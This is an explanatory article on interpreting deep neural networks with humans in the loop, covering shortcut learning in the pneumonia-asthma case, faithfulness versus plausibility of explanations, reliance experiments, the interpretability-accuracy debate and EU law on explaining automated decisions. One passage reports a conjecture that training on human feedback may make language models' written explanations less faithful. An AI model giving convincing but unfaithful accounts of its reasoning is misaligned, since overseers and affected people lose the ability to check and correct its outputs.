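# Human-in-the-loop interpretation of deep neural networks: when explanation must accompany accuracy

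## What an explanation of a neural network is, and what people contribute to it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a patient's record, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, by passing numbers through several layers of simple calculations. Engineers supply examples with the right answers attached instead of writing the network's rules, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. Such networks are often very accurate, but the people who build and use them usually cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretation is the attempt to explain why. In human-in-the-loop interpretation, a person does a necessary part of the work by naming what an algorithm has found inside the network, checking or correcting the explanation, or using it to make a decision.

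### From input to output

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, use a network for recognising handwritten digits that is small enough to describe in full. The input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. These go to a first layer of 32 hidden neurons, units that sit between the input and the output. Each neuron multiplies every input number by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

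activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The result is the neuron's activation for that image. A second layer of 32 neurons does the same with the first layer's 32 activations, and ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the second layer's. The network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest output. The network has about 26,400 weights. After training on 60,000 labelled images, it classifies 96.7% of new images correctly.

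Anyone who has a trained network's file can repeat every multiplication, but this only reproduces the output without explaining it. A single weight corresponds to nothing that people have a word for, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines perfectly well. The trained network, however, has millions of weights, and they knew nobody who could say how it tells a cat from a dog. They attribute this to how poorly the network compresses. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Researchers cannot readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers,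 and even the compressed versions mean nothing to a human reader.

Size only partly explains why neural networks are hard to read. Goworek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to directly write the weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. Astra set only 815 of the 20,486 weights to nonzero values, whereas a network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights. Two language models separately translated Astra's network back into ordinary program code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. When the team gave Astra the weights of networks they had trained on three new games, it recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. These figures are preliminary and come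 from a three-day project, but the contrast suggests that much of the opacity comes from training, which spreads a task over the weights and does nothing to keep them readable.

A model is opaque in this sense when people can inspect its calculations but can't tell from them why it gave an output, because the calculations are too many and too abstract. *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) distinguishes this from secrecy, where the owner of a commercial service keeps the model out of view. Publishing a secret model would let people inspect its calculations without making them any easier to understand.

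### What a test score can hide

Engineers usually judge a trained network by its test accuracy, the share of labelled examples held back from training that it gets right. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the collected data without being a proper reason for it. The held-back examples usually come from the same collection and contain the same shortcut. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could label everything orange a basketball and still score well on the test pictures.

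The best-known real case comes from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project of the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

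Another candidate was a set of if-then rules, which was less accurate but readable. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying of pneumonia. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If doctors had used such a model to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that made the risk low.

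The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because it was trained on the same kind of records, but nobody found the pattern inside the network. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) wrote only that the network "probably did" learn it. The team knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that no one had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which would lead the network to rate them as safe to send home. So the project did not use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but as one visible weight that a person could change.

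Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model that adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can view each f as a graph, or as a heat map where two features act together. The asthma graph again showed an effect in the wrong direction. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspect for the same reason, and the 1990s project had missed both. An expert can redraw or delete any of these graphs without changing the others. This is an inherently interpretable model, built so that a person can follow its calculation. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, a gain that recovers most of the lead of about 0.02 that the neural networks had held on the same data.

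Whether the asthma graph is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose that care. A test score computed from hospital records is the same for both uses, so seeing the difference requires someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma.

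### The main forms of explanation

People usually explain a trained network post hoc, meaning after training and without changing the network. A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an input, such as one region of a scan, a method estimates mattered to the output. It describes a single input, and Lipton warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different map. Concept-based explanations estimate how much the output depends on properties people already have words for, such as "striped" or a colour. Explanations by similar examples retrieve past cases that produced nearly the same activations in the hidden neurons, so that a doctor can compare a new tumour with earlier ones. Written explanations may come from a second model trained to imitate people's explanations or, with a language model, from the same system that gave the answer.

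### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the network's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, which they think may be the worst case, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning the network never used.

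An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, so they do better with the system than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. An explanation can also be faithful without improving decisions. A complete printout of a network's weights, for example, is perfectly faithful but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

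Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in deciding whether it is faithful, because a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems to pose a difficulty for any method with a human in the loop.

The argument rules out people's opinions of an explanation as evidence, but it allows tests in which people make predictions that the network's behaviour can prove wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The test assumes that models which behave alike also reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many such tests rely on this assumption, and left open whether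 it holds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem, since conclusions vary across tasks and models.

Written reasons call for particular caution. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training language models on human feedback may make their explanations less faithful. Perfect faithfulness is too much to expect, because an explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness for a given task or kind of input.

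### The four NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drawn up four principles for systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them as follows:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process. This principle sets no standard of quality.
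- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation. A developer and a patient may need different ones.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output. This differs from decision accuracy, since a correct answer can come with a false explanation.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when its confidence is high enough. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

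Explanation accuracy is nearly the same as faithfulness. An explanation can be meaningful without being plausible, because a person can understand it and still disbelieve it. None of the four principles is specifically about better decisions, though Phillips and colleagues list people's performance at a task as one way to measure whether an explanation is meaningful. That is reasonable as long as nobody also treats good performance as proof that the explanation is accurate, because the punctuation example shows that it is not.

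They found little work on testing knowledge limits. A confidence threshold would probably not have exposed the asthma problem either, because the records included asthma patients and the low predicted risk matched their actual outcomes.

### What people do

To help people name what a hidden neuron responds to, an algorithm may collect the images that activate it most strongly, or alter an image step by step to raise the activation. Lipton describes an experiment of the second kind, on a network probably trained on many animal pictures, in which people recognised dog faces all over the altered image. The concept a person assigns to a neuron in this way is called a neuron label. It can fit the images shown but miss other things that activate the same neuron. Language models can do some of this labelling. One that Goworek and colleagues tested identified the ball and the paddle in Astra's Breakout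 network without any description of the game.

People use knowledge from outside the data to check and correct a model. The pneumonia records showed that asthma patients survived, and doctors could explain why. Sometimes the expert cannot tell whether a correction is needed. In the later pneumonia model, predicted risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. They thought the second might reflect a change in how doctors treat the very old or might be an artifact of the model, but the graph alone could not show which explanation was right. When a correction is needed, the person makes an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, a neuron or a concept value.

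People who use an explanation to make a decision may never inspect the model. Phillips and colleagues mention a face examiner who compares two photographs while an algorithm indicates which parts of the face are useful. This explanation can help the examiner if it is accurate, but can lead to a wrong decision if it is not. The examiner may follow the algorithm when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). The examiner cannot tell from the photographs alone whether the algorithm used the parts it indicates, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts tend to trust explanations too much.

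## Whether accuracy alone justifies using an opaque model

If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than the available alternatives, refusing to use it seems to harm the people it would have helped. Several philosophers have therefore argued that a reliable model needs no explanation, even where errors have serious consequences. Buijsman (2026) collects their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* and replies that these philosophers overlook the people who work with the model.

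### The case for accuracy

Buijsman reads the case for accuracy as a view about just procedures. In the political philosopher John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. A criminal trial, for example, is just if it usually convicts the guilty and releases the innocent. A verdict is then justified because the court followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital may act on an opaque model's diagnoses if they are right often enough.

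Alex John London, one of the philosophers Buijsman answers, argued in 2019 that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works either, so it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. As Buijsman reports it, London concludes that where doctors don't understand the underlying causes, they should not put explainability ahead of accuracy, because a less accurate model misses some diseases and leads to unnecessary tests for some patients.

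A high test score is not enough to support the comparison with drugs, though. A drug trial compares the health of patients who took the drug with that of patients who did not, whereas a test score only compares a model's outputs with recorded answers. To meet the standard that aspirin meets, an opaque model would need a trial of what happens to patients when doctors use it. A defender of opaque models can accept this and reply that the mistake in the pneumonia case would have been to let the network decide who went home, a use that nobody had tested. This is a fair answer, but testing that use would have meant sending asthma patients home. The readable rule about asthma exposed the danger without such a test.

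Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe an output that nobody can trace. Their answer is computational reliabilism, which Durán had earlier developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that a person may believe a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In terms of probability:

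P(next results are trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

Their example is an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, without knowing how it arrived at the dose. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
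- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Reliability in this sense requires more than test accuracy. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test set and still be unreliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

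Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could give a doctor better grounds for belief. Suppose a second algorithm, P, produces a heat map or a decision tree meant to show how an opaque model, A, works. The doctor needs a reason to believe P, which may be misleading in ways she cannot see. They conclude that the problem of justifying belief has only moved from A to P. Yet by their own theory, tests could justify belief in P just as they justify belief in A, even if no one can follow P's calculations. The argument is also weak against inherently interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency either. They present reliabilism as a way to do without it, but later propose adding transparency to the evidence for reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient".

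Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its result, but that acting on the result needs further justification. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. For safety's sake, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the algorithm, so its accuracy does not settle whether to treat the baby immediately. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to deliberate about the result and discuss the options with patients. They think doctors can do this, and be responsible for the decision, without understanding the algorithm, just as doctors use MRI scanners they could not fully explain.

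Maya Krishnan's 2020 defence of opaque models, as Buijsman summarises it, addresses three problems that explanations are supposed to solve. The first is how to justify relying on an output, where her answer resembles Durán and Jongsma's. The second is how to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that auditors can find it by comparing outcomes across groups, and that engineers can reduce it without an explainable model. The third is what people should do when their own judgement conflicts with the model's. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the model considered. This last answer is the easiest to test because it concerns what people do with a model's advice.

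### When a person makes the final decision

Buijsman replies by first accepting, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-risk settings, an AI system usually advises a person who makes the final decision, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight. The outcome therefore depends on which advice the person follows. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that a reliable algorithm may make an expert's decisions worse, but leave this outside the scope of their paper.

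If a model's mistakes have no pattern that a person could detect, she should follow all of its advice when it is more accurate than she is on average, and none of it when it is less accurate. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) considers the harder case, where some mistakes do have a pattern and a person might catch them. The best result is then a team that is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Lipton makes a related point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control does little harm if the model errs only where people would err too, but supervision may be worthwhile if the model fails on cases that people find easy.

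To measure this, Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 participants, who made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. Without the initial decision, a correct final answer could mean that the advice helped or that the person already agreed with it. The team therefore counts only cases in which the advice contradicts the person's initial answer, and calculates two rates:

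AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second.

According to Buijsman, the participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and they earned extra money for each correct answer. The AI was 86% accurate. In the control group, people were right 55.5% of the time without its help and 53.9% of the time with it. Buijsman attributes this to underreliance, because people kept their initial answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

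That cannot be the whole explanation. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI was right about 86% of the reviews and people about 55.5%, then switching in 28% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would have raised people's accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. For accuracy to fall, people must have switched more often to a wrong answer than to a right one. Either they were remarkably bad at choosing when to switch, or the AI did worse on the reviews they saw than its overall accuracy suggests. In the latter case, the experiment would be weak evidence about accurate advice. The drop was also small, at 1.6 points.

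*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, provides better evidence from a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and chose whom to call for an interview. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had. He asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, and he built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured it, so he knew which choices were correct.

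Recruiters with the better AI (85% accurate, according to Buijsman) were less accurate than those with the worse one (75%). The recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, followed its recommendations less automatically and got better at working with it over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for the effect. When using the worse AI, they did better than inexperienced recruiters, but they did worse with the better AI and especially with the perfect one, where thinking independently could only introduce mistakes.

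Dell'Acqua explains the result with a small mathematical model. A candidate is good with probability p, and the machine gives a score s between 0 and 1. The number a measures the machine's precision: at a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0. After seeing the score, the recruiter's probability that the candidate is good is

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

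The recruiter can then go along with the machine, or spend effort C studying the candidate and certainly get the decision right. On the same scale, a correct decision is worth 1, so studying the candidate is worthwhile only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Otherwise the machine has already made the recruiter confident enough.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. A machine with a = 2 would be right 75% of the time by itself. The recruiter studies 80% of the candidates, and the final decision is wrong for 1% of all candidates. With a = 3 the machine alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but the recruiter studies only about 41% of the candidates, and wrong decisions rise to about 1.6%. With a = 10 the machine is almost never wrong, and wrong decisions nearly disappear. Joint accuracy therefore falls at first as the machine improves and then recovers. The recruiter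 accepts the few extra mistakes because the effort saved matters more to them, although an employer may see it differently. The assumption that effort always leads to the right answer is unrealistic, but Dell'Acqua expects a similar dip without it.

Telling people how accurate a model is seems to have little effect on how much they rely on it. Buijsman reports an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was only 60% accurate. Their reliance followed the accuracy they observed for themselves somewhat more closely, but they still agreed about 75% of the time with a model they had seen get only 55% of its answers right.

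A defender of accuracy could respond to these experiments by removing the person. In the hotel-review experiment, a model that really was right 86% of the time would have done far better alone than with people overruling it. Buijsman's reply at this stage is mostly practical, since organisations are unlikely to let high-risk systems act without human oversight. Durán and Jongsma's sepsis example gives another reason to keep a person involved, because an accurate prediction doesn't settle how to weigh the risks of treating against those of waiting. But where the decision follows directly from the prediction, the experiments support automation as strongly as they support explanation.

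### Whether explanations would help

The experiments show that an accurate model can fail to improve decisions, but they don't show that adding explanations would help. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI and did not test explanations. Buijsman concedes that the direct evidence is discouraging. Decisions improve little or not at all when researchers show people which features were important to an output, or what change to the input would have reversed it. This evidence also counts against Krishnan's suggestion that people only need to know which features the model considered.

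Buijsman's defence is that these methods do not really explain the models. In some of the same studies, people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do with a new input. Since understanding something usually helps a person predict it, he infers that the models remained opaque to them, and that the studies therefore provide little evidence about the effects of real understanding. Any failed explanation could be dismissed in this way, though the defence avoids this problem to the extent that the researchers measured understanding separately from the quality of decisions. Even so, the benefits of explanation remain a prediction about methods that mostly do not exist yet.

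The favourable evidence comes from a few studies of explanations that make an answer easier to check. Dell'Acqua's model suggests why such explanations might work. If an explanation halves the effort of checking in the example above, from 0.1 to 0.05, the recruiter with the 87.5% machine studies about 53% of the candidates instead of 41%, and errors fall from about 1.6% to 0.65%. An explanation that only makes the advice more convincing would lead to less checking and more errors, because a recruiter who already feels sure has no reason to check. Whether an explanation reduces overreliance may therefore depend on what it lets people verify.

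Buijsman also argues that giving and following explanations takes effort, so in ordinary life people probably would not demand them for important decisions unless they improved the results. London objected that people explain their own decisions imperfectly. Buijsman answers that others can still judge an imperfect explanation when they decide whether to agree. That seems right for disputes between colleagues, who can question each other's reasons, but it applies to a neural network only if the explanation is faithful.

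### Correcting mistakes afterwards

A procedure can also improve over time if people find and correct its mistakes. Someone who disagrees with a decision may object that the data was wrong or incomplete, and for that she needs to know what data the system used. She may also accept the data but dispute what the system concluded from it. Buijsman thinks this last objection requires an explanation of the decision, since people can't answer reasoning they haven't been given.

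He considers a way around this from Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who would let people propose a different boundary between acceptance and rejection and test it against the system's own. But nobody knows exactly where an opaque model's boundary lies. Even if the alternative gives a person the result she wants, it is unclear what the original got wrong in her case, and so why anyone should switch.

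The people responsible for a system need to keep mistakes from happening again. Sometimes the pattern of errors is enough to suggest the cause. Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light, presumably because of its colour and shape. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that expecting explanations to lead to targeted repairs may be wishful thinking, because engineers can do little to change a network except retrain it on other data. But researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, have isolated parts of a language model that cause particular behaviour and changed the behaviour by altering them. Such changes can have unintended effects elsewhere in the network, since its parts interact in so many ways.

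Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better outcomes even after all these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. But he claims that opaque systems will lead to better outcomes less often than their accuracy would suggest.

### What the person affected is owed

Other philosophers argue that people are owed explanations even if the outcomes would be the same without them. In Lipton's example, a rejected loan applicant may want an explanation so that she can strengthen her next application or challenge a false premise behind the decision. According to Buijsman, Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on both interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to understand a system of rules to pursue their goals within it, and they need to be able to hold someone to account when it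 treats them wrongly.

Bram Vaassen argues that opacity can undermine autonomy, because people can't shape their lives according to their own preferences if they have no idea how their choices will affect the decisions made about them. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems create and intensify relations in which some people hold power over others, and that in a democracy those relations must be legitimate. Even a system that produced ideal results for everyone could fail this test, just as a benevolent ruler whom nobody can question may govern well without legitimacy.

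Durán and Jongsma dispute part of this in the medical case. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive may fail to reflect the values of a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. They argue that her autonomy is threatened by the lack of choice, not by the algorithm's opacity. If the system lists several treatments and her doctor explains the risks of each, she can choose by her own values without knowing how the system ranked them. This works for a treatment she is free to refuse, but a rejected loan applicant has no such list to choose from.

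Telling people how to get a favourable decision may also make a model less accurate. Lipton notes that FICO, a company that produces credit scores in the United States, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. People who know which factors count can improve their score without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Vredenburgh's argument could still justify explanations here, because it does not depend on accuracy, but an argument based on outcomes would have to account for any lost accuracy.

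General information about a system meets some of these demands. An organisation can publish what its system is for, what quantity it optimises, how well it performs and whom it disadvantages, without explaining any single output. Buijsman has proposed a framework for this kind of disclosure. The information lets people argue that an organisation should not be using the system at all, but it does not help an applicant who thinks the system is acceptable in general and made a mistake about her.

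### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Despite these arguments, Buijsman thinks opaque models can be used in high-risk settings if people can explain the decision, even if they cannot explain the system that supported it. Current methods cannot properly explain deep neural networks, so a strict requirement to explain the system would exclude them from these settings altogether. Under his proposal, an organisation should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because the person would only agree or disagree with it.

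One example is a system for sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, without estimating whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors base the diagnosis on tests they understand. Another example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a study, one radiologist and an AI system instead read it independently, and a woman went for further tests if either of them flagged a possible cancer. This saved a good deal of work and detected more cancers. The last example is a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the others without AI assistance and approves many of them.

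The insurance example fits the proposal best, because nobody contests a claim that has been paid and an employee can explain every rejection. The others fit less well. In the screening study, a woman flagged only by the AI is sent for further tests because of an output no one can explain. Buijsman points out that the final diagnosis does not depend on the AI, but he grants that the referral is a high-stakes decision, since false alarms can have serious consequences. With the sepsis system, the doctor can explain a diagnosis by the tests she ordered, but perhaps not why the system never suggested a test that would have pointed to another disease. His argument about this system assumes that doctors remain skilled at choosing tests for themselves. If they come to depend on the suggestions, the recruiters' problem could reappear earlier, when tests are chosen.

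### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

The arguments so far are about whether people may use an existing opaque model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that engineers should instead build inherently interpretable models for such decisions. She thinks research on explaining black boxes has drifted away from the needs of real problems and perpetuates misconceptions. One of these, she says, is that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If she is right, much of the philosophical dispute is unnecessary, because hospitals would not have to choose between an accurate model and one they understand.

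In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) set out and criticise Rudin's reasoning. Rudin holds that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful to the model, leave out factors that mattered, and are rarely useful. A patient might be refused treatment because of a racial bias in the model while the explanation cites an innocent factor. Heat maps can also look almost the same for different answers. In one of her examples, the map for a picture's most probable label, such as "wolf", is hard to tell from the map for an unrelated label, such as "flute".

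Her positive argument concerns what researchers call the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given task, the set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

error(model) ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

Rudin claims that the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best typically include at least one simple enough for a person to understand. Engineers may have to search for it by studying the data and building better input features from what they learn, but they need not give up much accuracy. If an opaque model does well because it has found a hidden pattern, an interpretable model could use that pattern too.

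Crook and colleagues agree that engineers often reach for complex models without good reason, but doubt that the claim holds in every field. They use "hidden patterns" to mean complicated combinations of inputs that help predict the answer and that nobody can state simply. Their evidence is mainly historical. For decades, researchers in image recognition and language processing designed features by hand, with inadequate results. Performance improved greatly when deep networks began to learn their own features from large amounts of data. This happened even in language, which almost everyone masters as a child. People evidently know how to recognise a face or complete a sentence, but have trouble expressing that knowledge in terms of pixels or fragments of words.

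Past failures do not prove that an accurate interpretable model of images is impossible, but anyone who expects to find one in time for a particular project has to justify that expectation. Rudin denies that the trade-off is necessary and makes her claim about what is typical, while Crook and colleagues define the trade-off as one that exists for some real tasks, so both could be right. An interpretable model may have done so well on the pneumonia records because their features already meant something to a doctor, whereas the individual pixels of an X-ray mean nothing by themselves. Buijsman cites four studies, including work on public policy and fraud detection, that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate, though this does not settle whether the same is true for images or text.

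Lipton argues that a model usually called interpretable, such as a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short list of weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone could correctly read how a positive weight affects the prediction but wrongly conclude that vaccination causes flu. Rudin also makes this distinction, using "explanation" to mean an account of how the model works, not how the world works.

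Where interpretability does reduce accuracy, the question is whether the loss is acceptable. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable medical systems may be a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Their preference matters because patients gain nothing from an accurate system that their doctors ignore. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it may keep a model from working well beyond the data used to build it, or may spoil the decisions that clinicians make with it. On that view, a hospital cannot choose between an opaque model and an interpretable one from a small difference in test accuracy, and would have to compare how well its doctors treat patients with each.

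## What the law requires to be explained

The law partly reflects the moral arguments for a right to explanation. In the European Union, data protection law covers decisions that a computer makes by itself, and the newer AI Act covers many decisions that people make with the help of AI. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. None of these laws forbids a model simply because it is opaque, and they differ in who must explain what to whom.

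### Automated decisions and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person may still request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

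Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The preamble mentions a right to obtain an explanation, but neither article uses the word "explanation", which left room for dispute over how much a company had to reveal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled much of this dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

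The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The company had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but she could not tell from this how the score came about. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless concluded that the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, even though the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

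The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the company had to give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

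The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation both of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complicated. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should also understand how the company used them, but the release is not binding. The CJEU's main reason was that CK cannot make full use of her right to contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it.

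Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A formula, like a printout of a network's weights, may be faithful to the model but of no use to CK.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, one that told CK the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. A company can provide this even for an opaque network by changing one value in the applicant's record, running the network again and seeing whether the result changes. This describes the network's behaviour correctly without anyone needing to know how it reached either result. But if a network uses dozens of facts about a person, many different changes may reverse the result, and the ruling gives no rule for choosing among them, so a company could mention the one that embarrasses it least.

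A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out. The European Commission proposed amendments to parts of the GDPR in November 2025, but a briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes them as still under negotiation.

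### Decisions that people make with AI

If a loan officer looks at a score and then decides, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the applicant no right to an explanation. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The gap remains where the officer really does weigh the score against other evidence, so the applicant can lose her right to an explanation under the GDPR because a human was involved.

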